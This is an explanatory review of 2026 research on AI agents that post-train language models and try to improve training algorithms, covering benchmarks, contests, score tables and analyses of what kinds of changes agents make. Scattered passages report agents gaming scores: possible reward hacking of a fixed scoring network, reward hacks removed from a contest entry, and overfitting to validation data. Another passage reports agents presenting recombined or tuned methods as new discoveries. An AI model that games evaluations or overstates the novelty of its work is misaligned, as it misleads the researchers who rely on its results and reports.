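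A team of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight GPUs, worked on Qwen3-4B-Base for 104 hours. The researchers gave the agents no advice on how to do the research. The table shows the held-out scores under rules the researchers had fixed in advance, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as the official model.

| Held-out task | Base model | Agents' model | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 3.4 | 29.7 | 42.2 |
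| Logic | 11.4 | 63.7 | 81.0 |
| Code | 18.3 | 34.9 | 31.4 |
| Knowledge | 7.8 | 36.0 | 36.4 |
| Instruction following | 11.5 | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| Multi-step action | 0.0 | 78.8 | 65.9 |
| Mean | 8.7 | 46.7 | 48.0 |

The difference between the two means is well within the margin of error. Zhou and colleagues later retested the models with longer answer limits, because two Qwen reasoning models included for comparison had often reached the limit before answering. In the retest, the agents' model scored 48.2 and the official model scored 47.9, again too close to separate. On the development suite, they scored 67.3 and 66.5, respectively.

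This is much stronger evidence than a win on a single benchmark, but "agents match the vendor" overstates the result. The score of the agents' model depends heavily on the suite's test of multi-step action, which uses household tasks in a text-based game. Without that test, their model trails the official one by 4.2 points. The agents trained their model on solutions from the same game, although the held-out tasks were of different types. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the better of Qwen's two reasoning models, is also the same size and scored 63.0 in the second measurement.

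The ban on teachers still allowed data that others had distilled from stronger models. A single collection of such reasoning traces made up between 76% and 87% of the public data in each agent's first training mixture. The agents' jobs used 3,086 GPU hours, about 300 times what one PostTrainBench task allows, and the whole campaign cost roughly $11,800. Zhou and colleagues ran only one campaign with one base model, so nobody knows how reliably a team like this would succeed.

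### Ways to make agents better at post-training

The simplest way to help an agent is to tell it what experienced people do, and *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this with written workflows and rules for planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and record-keeping. For example, the agent must inspect the benchmark's prompt format before preparing data, use one fixed training framework, and try a small run before a large one. After each evaluation, it looks at 15 randomly chosen answers and decides whether the main failures come from the data, the training or the prompt template.

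On PostTrainBench, this raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2 to 26.9 in OpenAI's Codex harness. The weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained more, from 12.1 to 19.6, in a different harness. Much of the benefit seems to come from fewer failed steps. When Yu and colleagues removed the evaluation rules, the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 22.8%. Their other removal tests are harder to interpret. With Qwen3-4B as the base model, removing only the training rules cut the score from 32.6 to 20.2, below the 26.7 the agent got with no rules. Either the remaining rules work badly without the missing ones or results vary a lot between runs.

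AutoTrainess also requires the agent to use full-parameter training for supervised fine-tuning, and allows reinforcement learning only when recent results support it. A higher score under these rules therefore partly reflects the human expertise behind them.

Gao and colleagues instead trained the agent on the experience, changing its weights. Their automatic pipeline turned published datasets and existing evaluations into RSI-Dojo, a set of 281 post-training tasks. Stronger models attempted these tasks, and the researchers kept 324 sessions that improved the model being post-trained and avoided common mistakes. They then fine-tuned two open models on those sessions. On PostTrainBench, the score of the smaller model, with 9 billion weights, rose from 7.7 to 16.5. The larger model's score, with 35 billion weights, rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above the 27.8 that GPT-5.5 got in the same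 setting. Both models used AutoTrainess's guidance before and after fine-tuning, so these gains are in addition to any from the guidance.

Fine-tuning made the larger model far more reliable. It completed at least one training run in all 28 tasks, up from 15, and improved on the base model in 26, up from 11. It remained weak at competition maths and creative writing, probably because few or none of the sessions it learned from showed how to make progress on them. Gao and colleagues say they haven't closed the recursive loop, since their trained model improves smaller models but hasn't trained its own successor.

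*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger-scale test, in which a system from Amazon post-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public competition on logic puzzles. In each round, eight identical agents started from the same human-checked training setup and explored different changes. Another agent then summarised the results, and a "meta agent" rewrote the search instructions for the next round. An earlier design had failed. It used specialised agents that passed half-finished work to one another, like a human team.

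| Round | Internal score | Competition leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting setup | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents raised the internal score sharply, mostly through gains on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score barely changed. The meta agent concluded that the internal score had become misleading. For round 4, it asked for changes that might lower that score while improving the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle in the training data. The final leaderboard score was 0.86, just below the best human entry's 0.87, and ranked eighth of about 4,000 on 1 June 2026.

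Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as a discovery about how to do the research. It is a more interesting change than a new learning rate, but people had already written fixed instructions telling the meta agent to trust the leaderboard over the internal score and to watch the gap between them. The gain that followed the reversal was only 0.01, in a single campaign. Shi and colleagues call the leaderboard score held-out, but their system read it after every round and used it to plan the next one.

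### Where the gains came from

None of these studies cleanly separates the gains from better data, known recipes and new methods. Athanor comes closest, because Zhou and colleagues recorded the ancestry of every model. The scores below are development-suite results for the best ancestor of the final model at each stage.

| Stage | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.1 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 49.7 | 33.6 |
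| Reinforcement learning | 61.7 | 12.0 |
| Averaging and extrapolating the weights of several models | 65.5 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own best answers | 66.1 | 0.6 |

About two-thirds of the gain came from fine-tuning on example answers, where the agents' main decision was which data to use. More than half of that portion required no research, since the human-written starter code reached 36.4 when run unchanged. These shares are approximate because the stages build on one another and the best ancestors came from different agents, but good data and standard recipes appear to account for most of the gain.

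The agents' most original contribution was a change to reinforcement learning. One agent noticed that its fine-tuned model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most probable next token, which is how the evaluator ran most tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help because it trained on randomly sampled answers, which rarely contained these loops. The agent therefore generated a quarter of the training answers by always choosing the most probable token, so that repetitive answers would appear and score badly. Repetition loops in a small validation set fell from 86 to 18. Together with a rebuilt set of training problems, the change raised the model's score from 49.7 to 57.3, and the agent's three teammates soon copied the change.

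This was a good diagnosis and a sensible fix that would please a human researcher, but the fix only modestly changes an existing algorithm. AI4AI-Bench tests more directly whether agents can change how a model learns.

The choice of data, by contrast, was surprisingly narrow. All four Athanor agents chose the same main collection within an hour, and none ran a controlled comparison with another collection. They checked the format, length and difficulty of the examples but rarely whether the answers were correct. Later attempts to build on different data scored lower, and the agents abandoned them. The best score reached 60 within a day and rose by only about seven points over the next three days.

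On PostTrainBench too, agents mostly relied on known recipes. Rank and colleagues found that every agent used supervised fine-tuning as its main method. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, and Opus 4.6 did so in just 3% of tasks. Gao and colleagues found that early gains usually came from correcting the output format, including the marker that ends a model's output. Further gains then came from choosing and filtering data better. Some agents also trained on a larger model's outputs, which Athanor forbids but PostTrainBench allows if the agent runs the larger model locally. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in 10 runs.

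### How rarely agents change strategy

Lim and colleagues analysed 1,338 attempts at PostTrainBench tasks, each of which could contain many training runs. Agents changed strategy in 74 of the 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, or 2.1%. This figure is the share of transitions between runs, though it is widely repeated as the share of runs in which agents switch strategy.

By strategy, Lim and colleagues mean three things: the training algorithm, the source of the data, and the sequence of training stages. Everything else counts as execution, including hyperparameters, data formatting and bug fixes. If V* is the best score any strategy could reach, V*(s₁) is the best score possible with the agent's first strategy s₁, and V is the score it actually gets, then for an agent that never switches

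V* − V = [V* − V*(s₁)] + [V*(s₁) − V]

Better execution shrinks only the second bracket. The first stays the same however many hours the agent spends on tuning.

The definition somewhat understates how much agents change their approach, because it sorts data sources into only three types: curated, self-generated and mixed. An agent that replaces one public dataset with a much better one isn't counted as changing strategy, though such a choice can matter a great deal. Staying with a strategy can also be right. On function calling, no agent switched, and some did very well.

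The agents don't seem to choose their first method by thinking carefully about the task. Claude Code began with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, in 72% of the attempts that Lim and colleagues could classify. Codex began in 90% of them with a method that trains a small add-on and takes less compute. This difference held for every combination of benchmark and base model. Even on competition maths, where scores stayed close to zero, no agent harness switched methods in more than 11% of attempts.

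Lim and colleagues then tested why, using Opus 4.6 and the smallest base model on three benchmarks. They gave the agent a journal, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed its results. These additions helped a lot with execution, and the agent closed 75% of the gap to the official model instead of 49%. In one representative run per benchmark, the agent followed all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, the second agent recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews. The main agent wrote the code for it but never ran it, and trained 14 versions with supervised fine-tuning instead.

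The agent could switch approaches when the researchers told it which alternative to try. They did this in a copy of a run made partway through, and the copy beat the original on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.4 points. When they asked the agent to reconsider without naming an alternative, it always chose to continue as before. The researchers chose when to intervene and which alternative to suggest, and they used only one run per benchmark, so the experiment shows that a better approach existed in those runs, but not that switching usually helps.

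These results come from Opus 4.6 and other models that are now old, and ten hours on one GPU leaves little room for reinforcement learning. With newer models and far more computing power, the Athanor agents moved from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning and then to merging, but their starter code already included all three methods, and they kept returning to the same data. In A-Evolve-Training, a separate agent reconsidered the search after every round. Lim and colleagues similarly recommend an explicit choice after each evaluation between continuing and switching. They also propose training agents on pairs of copied runs, one that continued and one that switched, so that the agents learn when to switch.

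## Whether agents tune settings or change how a model learns

On PostTrainBench, agents mostly picked a known training recipe and adjusted it. A better learning algorithm could matter more for recursive self-improvement, because everyone who trains a model afterwards can use it. Developers still benefit from Adam, a popular update rule that researchers only had to design once. Work on systems code, by contrast, stops producing gains once the chips run at full speed. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether agents can improve training algorithms and recorded what kinds of changes they made.

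### Ten algorithms to improve

The benchmark consists of ten research repositories, each with a starting model and a working training algorithm. An agent gets four hours on one B300, a data-centre GPU, to read the code, change it and test ideas. It can run a quick proxy test any number of times. It then submits only its source code, so any weights it trained are discarded. The researchers run the code from scratch for up to twelve hours. An evaluator hidden from the agent then scores the last three saved versions of the model, and the best score counts. The repository's original algorithm goes through the same procedure.

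The proxy isn't always independent of the final test. In one task, it uses 2,000 of the final test's 10,000 images. But the agent can't run the final test, so it can't keep adjusting its code until that score rises.

Eight of the repositories train a model, for example by fine-tuning it on code or by reinforcement learning. The other two do no training as shipped. One averages the weights of 72 image models, and the other prunes a language model, setting most of its weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. Agents improve existing models, and in some tasks they must keep the original architecture. No task requires a new foundation-model architecture.

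### How the scale works

A solve rate and an image-quality score have different units, so Chi and colleagues convert every result to a common scale. An uninformative model scores 0, the shipped algorithm scores 0.1, and the best possible result scores 1. If x is a result at least as good as the shipped algorithm's result b, and x* is the best possible result, then

σ(x) = 0.1 + 0.9 × (φ(x) − φ(b)) / (φ(x*) − φ(b))

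The function φ puts the measure on a sensible scale where higher values are always better. Results worse than b fall between 0 and 0.1, and an attempt scores 0 if it produces no usable model.

In the pruning task, the agent has to remove about 70% of the weights of a language model with 6.7 billion of them. The measure is perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss per token, so φ(x) = −ln x. The shipped algorithm leaves a perplexity of 53.4, which is a loss of ln 53.4 = 3.98 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). One submission reached 16.2, or 2.79 nats. The best possible perplexity is 1, or 0 nats. The submission therefore removed 1.19 of the 3.98 nats, about 30% of the distance, and scored

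0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37

The raw perplexities would have suggested that it had covered 71% of the distance.

On several tasks, the top of the scale is unattainable. For example, a perplexity of 1 would mean predicting every token with certainty, and ordinary text isn't that predictable. Comparing a score with 0.1 is therefore more informative than comparing it with 1.

### What agents achieved

Chi and colleagues tested six models in coding harnesses, most at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. This gave 29 configurations and 290 attempts. The mean score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, averaged 0.250 across its effort levels. In 124 of the attempts, the agent did worse than the algorithm it started with.

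The table shows the results by task, with the mean score over all 29 configurations.

| Task | Measure | Shipped algorithm | Best attempt | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Solve rate | 0.170 | 1.00 | 0.338 |
| Pruning | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.325 |
| Preference optimisation | Instruction following | 0.424 | 0.622 | 0.187 |
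| Reinforcement learning for an image generator | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.171 |
| Unlearning (making a model forget given facts) | Balanced score | 0.887 | 1.03 | 0.151 |
| Weight averaging | Image accuracy | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.121 |
| Reward modelling | Accuracy (%) | 74.9 | 77.1 | 0.097 |
| Fine-tuning on code | Pass rate | 0.127 | 0.138 | 0.091 |
| Generating molecules | Test loss (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0.089 |
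| Distillation for maths | Accuracy | 0.436 | 0.449 | 0.086 |

Sokoban and pruning account for much of the overall mean, which falls to 0.124 without them. On the bottom four tasks, the average attempt was slightly worse than doing nothing. The jump in aesthetic score may be partly reward hacking, because agents could train the image generator against the fixed scoring network that the final test uses.

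### Which parts of the code they changed

A language model sorted the edits in each submission into eight kinds. Four of them affect how the run goes:

- how long it trains and how often it saves
- hyperparameters such as the learning rate
- which saved version to keep
- how many weights to train, and where

The other four affect how the model learns, through the loss, the supervision (the signal it learns from), the update rule or the data. This analysis did not include Kimi K3. The other five models made 263 submissions that had a change to classify. Of these, 141 changed only how the run goes, and 122 made at least one change to how the model learns, most often to the loss (87 submissions) or the supervision (66).

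The rule is fairly lenient, since one new loss term or a different selection of data puts a submission in the second group. More than half of the submissions still didn't qualify, although the task was to improve the training algorithm.

The submissions also changed the length of the run or how often it saved in 96% of cases, but this figure is less revealing because agents that made these changes were following instructions. The Sokoban instructions tell agents to submit a long-running recipe and to check its policy for saving, and the other tasks' instructions use most of the same wording.

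### Whether changing the algorithm causes the higher score

Submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. But the agents chose whether to make such changes, and Chi and colleagues point out that the stronger systems did so more often. Submissions with these changes also had the higher average within four of the five models, so differences between models can't explain the whole gap.

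Differences between tasks are harder to rule out as the cause of the gap. On Sokoban, the agents with perfect scores replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated puzzles, labelled every step with the best move, and trained the model to copy those moves. Without Sokoban, the two averages are 0.182 and 0.128, so that task accounts for almost half of the gap. Pruning could account for much of the rest. On that task, 27 of the 29 configurations beat the shipped algorithm, and an agent that adds training to a task that had none has probably changed how the model learns. A comparison within each task would help settle this, but Chi and colleagues don't report one.

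The benchmark also doesn't give every method the same amount of training. Every submission has the same twelve-hour limit, but the shipped Sokoban algorithm finishes after 46 minutes, so some of the improvement over the baseline may come from longer training. This probably matters less for the gap between the two groups, since nearly all submissions in both changed the run's length or saving.

Chi and colleagues also varied reasoning effort. The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% at the lowest level to 64% at the highest, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. They conclude that effort helps mainly by making agents more likely to attempt such changes. The table gives the shares at each level, with the average scores of the five models in the analysis of edits.

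| Reasoning effort | Changed how the model learns | Mean score | Mean score without Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-5.6 models only) | 8% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Low | 39% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Medium | 33% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| High | 49% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Extra high | 65% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Maximum | 64% | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Scores rise with the share of submissions that change how the model learns, but only loosely. From low to medium effort, scores went up even though fewer submissions changed how the model learns. From high to extra high, the share rose by 16 percentage points, but the score without Sokoban barely changed. Opus 5 did worse at its two highest effort levels, mainly because it solved fewer than a quarter of the Sokoban puzzles there, compared with all of them at the three lower levels.

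With more effort, the GPT-5.6 models' median number of evaluations during the four hours also rose from 4 to 16, and their median number of edited lines rose from 18 to 246. Agents at the two lowest effort levels failed outright more often, receiving 12 of the 19 zero scores. An agent that tests four times as many ideas and reliably submits working code should do better whether it tunes settings or changes how the model learns.

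Separating these explanations requires intervening in what agents change. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Beneath the Diff*, using autoresearch, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits a training script and keeps each edit that improves a validation score. In a comparison that Chi and colleagues cite, autoresearch lost to classical methods of tuning hyperparameters. One of the four tasks in *Beneath the Diff* was to pretrain a language model with 124 million weights in five-minute runs. In the first 50 or so rounds, the agent made a broad mix of changes to the optimiser, architecture and data. By round 200, 74% of accepted edits adjusted the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser's settings, such as extending a warm-up from 200 steps to 220.

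The late edits improved the validation score but did little for text from other sources. After 300 rounds, the validation loss had fallen by 0.142 nats per token, but only 41% of that gain, about 0.058 nats, carried over to separate tests. A control that picked edits at random from a fixed pool lowered the validation loss by only 0.073 nats, but 78% of that gain carried over, so it did almost as well on the separate tests (about 0.057 nats). On this task, most of the gain from the agent's adaptive search came from fitting the validation data.

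He and colleagues then pushed the agent towards more varied edits. They weighted each new candidate by 1/p, where p was the share of recent accepted edits of the same kind, so a kind with a 50% share got a weight of 2 and one with a 5% share got 20. They also rejected candidates that closely resembled earlier accepted edits. Averaged over the four tasks, the agent kept 99% of its original gain on the score it was optimising. The share of the gain that carried over to tests the loop never used rose from 41% to 67%.

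This is better evidence of cause than the gap in AI4AI-Bench, because the researchers changed the agent's choice of edits. It also fits the experiment by Lim and colleagues in which agents did better after the researchers named an alternative strategy. But varied edits aren't the same as new learning algorithms, and He and colleagues used small models and short runs. Changing how a model learns probably causes part of the higher score, especially where a much better method is already known, as with imitation on Sokoban. An agent that made this change would typically gain less than the gap of 0.100 suggests.

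### Why FML-bench finds the opposite

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, May 2026) described research agents as "algorithmic-first". Its 18 tasks come from public research codebases in areas such as privacy, fairness and learning from few examples. The paper compared six agents, from a simple hill-climber to tree search and evolutionary search, all using GPT-5.4. Each agent had three runs per task, with 100 steps per run. One PhD student classified five randomly chosen steps from each run, 1,620 in total. For all six agents, most edits proposed in these steps changed what the paper calls the learning recipe.

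The two studies define an algorithmic change differently. In FML-bench, Zou and colleagues include optimisers and schedules along with losses and update rules. In AI4AI-Bench, Chi and colleagues treat hyperparameters such as the learning rate as run settings. The late edits that He and colleagues observed could therefore count as algorithmic in FML-bench and as tuning in AI4AI-Bench. But Zou and colleagues also have a separate category for configuration, so it isn't clear where they would put a small change to a warm-up. They show the shares only in a chart, so readers can't recount them under the stricter definition.

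They also classified proposals, many of which fail or get discarded, whereas Chi and colleagues classified the code that agents finally submitted. He and colleagues offer an explanation of why proposals and surviving edits might differ. If an agent proposes edits of kind c with probability π(c), and a share α(c) of them pass the test, then the share of kind c among accepted edits is proportional to

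π(c) × α(c)

Small adjustments are accepted fairly reliably, while deeper changes often make results worse before they work. Suppose 70% of an agent's proposals change the algorithm and 5% of those are accepted, while 30% adjust settings and 25% of those are accepted. Settings changes would then make up about 68% of accepted edits (0.075 out of 0.110), even though most proposals were algorithmic. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured the acceptance rates in either benchmark. The agent also sees its past successes and tends to imitate them, which narrows the search further.

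The tasks matter too, because several of FML-bench's starting algorithms are basic and have well-known replacements. Both benchmarks include an unlearning task with a small Llama model and the same collection of fictional authors to forget. FML-bench starts with plain gradient ascent, which trains the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability. AI4AI-Bench starts with NPO, a more sophisticated method. An agent in FML-bench can therefore make an obvious algorithmic improvement by switching to something like NPO, an improvement AI4AI-Bench already includes. The six agents in FML-bench covered between 79% and 97% of the distance to the best possible score on this task, while the mean of 0.151 in AI4AI-Bench corresponds to about 6%. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the measures differ, but FML-bench's weaker starting point probably explains much of the gap.

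An algorithmic change is also riskier in AI4AI-Bench than in FML-bench. In FML-bench, a complete validation run takes at most 40 minutes and the agent gets 100 steps, so it loses little by trying a bad idea. In AI4AI-Bench, the agent has four hours to prepare code for a run of up to twelve hours, which it can't try in full beforehand.

Differences in instructions probably explain less. FML-bench's prompts invite "entirely new algorithms", but AI4AI-Bench's Sokoban instructions also say that agents may replace the provided method. AI4AI-Bench used newer models, so model age doesn't explain the result either, unless newer models have become less inclined to change algorithms.

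FML-bench also found that the kind of edit alone didn't predict how well an agent did, because its effect depended on the agent and the task. This is a reason not to treat algorithmic edits as better in themselves. The hill-climber, which keeps only edits that immediately help, had a mean improvement of 0.192, and the most elaborate tree search had 0.193, on a scale where 1 is roughly the whole range of a measure. Of the seven agents, the hill-climber did best on the nine tasks where improvements were easy to find but came sixth on the nine harder ones.

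Zou and colleagues built the seventh agent to use this pattern. It starts as a hill-climber and switches to several parallel searches when progress stalls. It averaged 0.208, a small lead, and its search used some measurements from the earlier runs on the same tasks. Even so, the result suggests that the right amount of exploration depends on whether small changes still work.

### How new the changes are

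Even the most successful algorithmic changes in AI4AI-Bench mostly used established methods. In the pruning task, one agent chose which weights to keep by a different rule, then trained the pruned model to imitate the original, and reached a perplexity of just over 13. Its first attempt had scored 572, which the agent traced to a bug that made the pruning code read data from layer 31 instead of layer 0.

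In the weight-averaging task, an agent rewrote the test so that one evaluation took 0.38 seconds, down from about 190. It then compared five ways of combining the 72 models. A "greedy soup", which adds a model to the average only if it helps, scored 0.7025 on the proxy, and weights learned by gradient descent scored 0.7020. Both agents did careful engineering and sensible diagnosis, but researchers had long used distillation and greedy soups.

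*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether agents can invent methods. Each of its 140 tasks isolates one component, such as a loss or an optimiser, and locks the rest of the training set-up. Agents see the code of strong human methods and must beat them in several settings. On each measure, the weakest human method scores 0 and the strongest usually scores 50. Of the five models tested on every task, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 36.0, compared with 42.6 for the best human methods.

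Lyu and colleagues also replaced a prompt asking for scientific innovation with one asking for engineering improvements. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same with either prompt, while weaker models did better with the engineering one. This suggests that asking for new methods doesn't help a model that is mainly good at tuning, though the comparison measured scores and not the kinds of edits the models made.

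Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods available to them and presented the result as new. New components were rare, and the agents seldom explained why those components should work. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus tended to search over hyperparameters and describe this as discovering a method. All of these models are older than the ones in AI4AI-Bench, so newer agents may do better.

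## Contests to train small models faster

In a pretraining contest, an agent tries to make a small language model better or faster to train, and it can change the architecture, the learning algorithm and the systems code together. Most of these contests grew out of two public projects. One is nanochat, a compact codebase for training a chatbot, published by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy. He later published autoresearch, which has an agent work on a small version of nanochat's training script. The other is the older NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small GPT model as quickly as possible.

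### One script and one score

Each time the agent edits the script, autoresearch trains a model from scratch for exactly five minutes on one GPU. Code that the agent is not allowed to change then scores the model on validation text, and the agent keeps the edit only if the score improved.

The score is in bits per byte (BPB):

BPB = −(1 / (N ln 2)) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum is the usual pretraining loss, dividing by ln 2 converts it from nats to bits, and N is the length of the text in bytes. A byte has eight bits, so a model with a BPB of 1 could compress the text to an eighth of its size. Counting bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

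A training run's duration is the number of steps times the time per step, so an agent can improve its score by making steps faster, usually through systems code, or by getting the model to learn more from each step. A faster GPU also improves the score, so results from different chips aren't comparable.

The NanoGPT speedrun measures how long it takes to train a model with 124 million weights to a validation loss of 3.28 nats per token. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, explains that entrants can change almost anything except the data. A newer optimiser track allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. It counts training steps instead of time, so faster code doesn't help.

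### Karpathy's and Recursive's results

In March 2026, Karpathy reported that autoresearch had run about 700 experiments on nanochat. About 20 of the changes also improved a larger model, and together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The 11% reduction is modest, but it is evidence that improvements found on a small model can carry over to a larger one, which many of these experiments never test.

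Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports results from June for a system that runs many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones.

| Test | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat autoresearch | BPB (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Seconds (lower is better) | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench (235 GPU kernels) | Score (higher is better) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

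The previous best on nanochat came from autoresearch@home, a project in which dozens of people and hundreds of agents pool their improvements. Recursive removed some minor reward hacks from that entry and ran it on the same type of GPU as its own solution. Recursive's solution took roughly 1.3 times less training to reach the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run. However, the score comes from the same measure that guided the search, so much of the gain may not carry over to other text, as He and colleagues found with autoresearch.

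Recursive's speedrun gain was 2.8%. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates that each further 1% costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, Recursive's gain would have cost about $7,000. On the kernels, where a score of 1.0 is the estimated hardware limit, Recursive closed 18% of the remaining gap.

Karpathy's script was already well optimised, so Recursive also started its system from a plain Transformer with a standard optimiser. The system cut BPB from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than autoresearch@home's best. Recursive cautions that the system may not have rediscovered its improvements independently, since the underlying models may already have learned many public techniques. The result was 0.0235 BPB worse than the system achieved when it started from Karpathy's script, so the better starting point seems to have helped.

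### Long runs on the optimiser track

Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training models, has run the largest public tests on the speedrun's optimiser track. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 GPU hours. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry it was measured against.

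The agents could read other contestants' public submissions and relied on them heavily. Opus's winning entry used Contra-Muon, another contestant's method. Opus found the method only when it checked the submissions again after the researchers restarted it. In a separate run, the researchers required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August, describes 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, while the latest record claim from the public contest was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 did best with 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 reached 2,920 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3,042. GPT-5.5 reached 3,234 in about a day. It had reached 2,950 in May, but with access to public entries and much more time.

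An agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look better by chance. Prime Intellect therefore accepted a record only if the mean loss of eight runs on fixed seeds was below 3.27859, a result that would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries. The ranking of models is noisier. After 24 hours, two runs by the same model typically differed by 54 steps, while Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps. Fable 5's final lead is much larger, but its best run lasted 8.7 days, compared with 2.9 days for Opus 5's.

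Most of the models found similar ideas, and the stronger ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models dropped a method after one bad run, or counted a crash in their own code as a failure of the method. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retried failed methods after the training recipe changed. Late in its run, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

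An experiment by Kimi K3 comes close to ordinary research. It concerned Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun. If the averaged gradient for a weight matrix is G = UΣVᵀ, Muon moves the weights along UVᵀ, so the few directions that dominate G don't dominate the update. Computing this exactly is slow, so the code repeatedly applies

s ← as + bs³ + cs⁵

to the singular values s, the entries of Σ, which pushes them towards 1. The standard coefficients left them between about 0.68 and 1.13. Kimi K3 built a small simulation, found coefficients that brought them to between 0.98 and 1.00, and tried them in a real training run. The loss rose slightly, from 3.2868 to 3.2890, so the agent rejected its own hypothesis.

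In *NanoGPT-Bench*, from the company Intology, agents recovered only 9.3% of the human progress and used most of their compute to tune hyperparameters. They sometimes reasoned about algorithmic changes but tended not to implement them. This result isn't directly comparable to Fable 5's 82%, because Intology measured training time instead of steps, and Prime Intellect reports each model's best run. Still, agents have improved a lot since 2025, when *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that they struggled to reproduce known records even with detailed hints.

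### Where the winning changes came from

The contests differ in what they allow, which largely determines which parts of the model the agents changed.

| Agents | Changes that helped | Already public? |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's autoresearch | Mostly settings, with two changes to the architecture | Unclear |
| Recursive on nanochat | Architecture (short-context memory, attention); learning algorithm (extra losses, optimiser, weight-decay schedule); systems code (compiler settings) | Unclear, but the models may know many public techniques |
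| Prime Intellect, May | Optimiser, schedule and starting weights | Mostly, in other contestants' entries |
| Prime Intellect, August | The same parts | Similar methods were, though agents had no internet access |

Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the August runs. It isn't sure whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the contest, where small refinements bring gains quickly.

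People also win these contests mostly with known ideas. METR (2026) sorted the human and AI-assisted records on the main speedrun by whether their ideas were imported from elsewhere, adapted or invented. Together, the records had made training about 31 times faster by March 2026. Imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0 and invented ideas a factor of 1.6. These factors multiply, so invention accounts for about 14% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. An agent that combines published methods is therefore doing much of what human record-holders did.

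But invention has become more important. Muon was the only invented idea among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records introduced something new. METR found four records that credit AI agents and considered the agents' contributions fairly shallow.

### Whether a conventional optimiser would do as well

If agents mostly adjust settings, a conventional algorithm might get the same gains without a language model. This objection is based on the study Chi and colleagues cite, in which autoresearch lost to two classical methods, CMA-ES and TPE.

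CMA-ES keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the settings, samples candidates from it, then shifts and reshapes it towards those that scored well. TPE divides past trials into good ones and the rest, and estimates how common each setting x is among the good trials, l(x), and among the rest, g(x). It then favours settings where l(x)/g(x) is high. Both methods use only settings and scores, with no information about what a learning rate does.

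In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) took 14 settings from Karpathy's script, including the number of layers, the batch size and several learning rates. Each method got 24 hours of GPU time and three attempts. Some language-model agents could change only these settings, while others could rewrite the whole script.

| Method | Could change | BPB (mean ± standard deviation) |
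|---|---|---|
| Starting script | | 0.991 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Whole script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Whole script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| CMA-ES combined with Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

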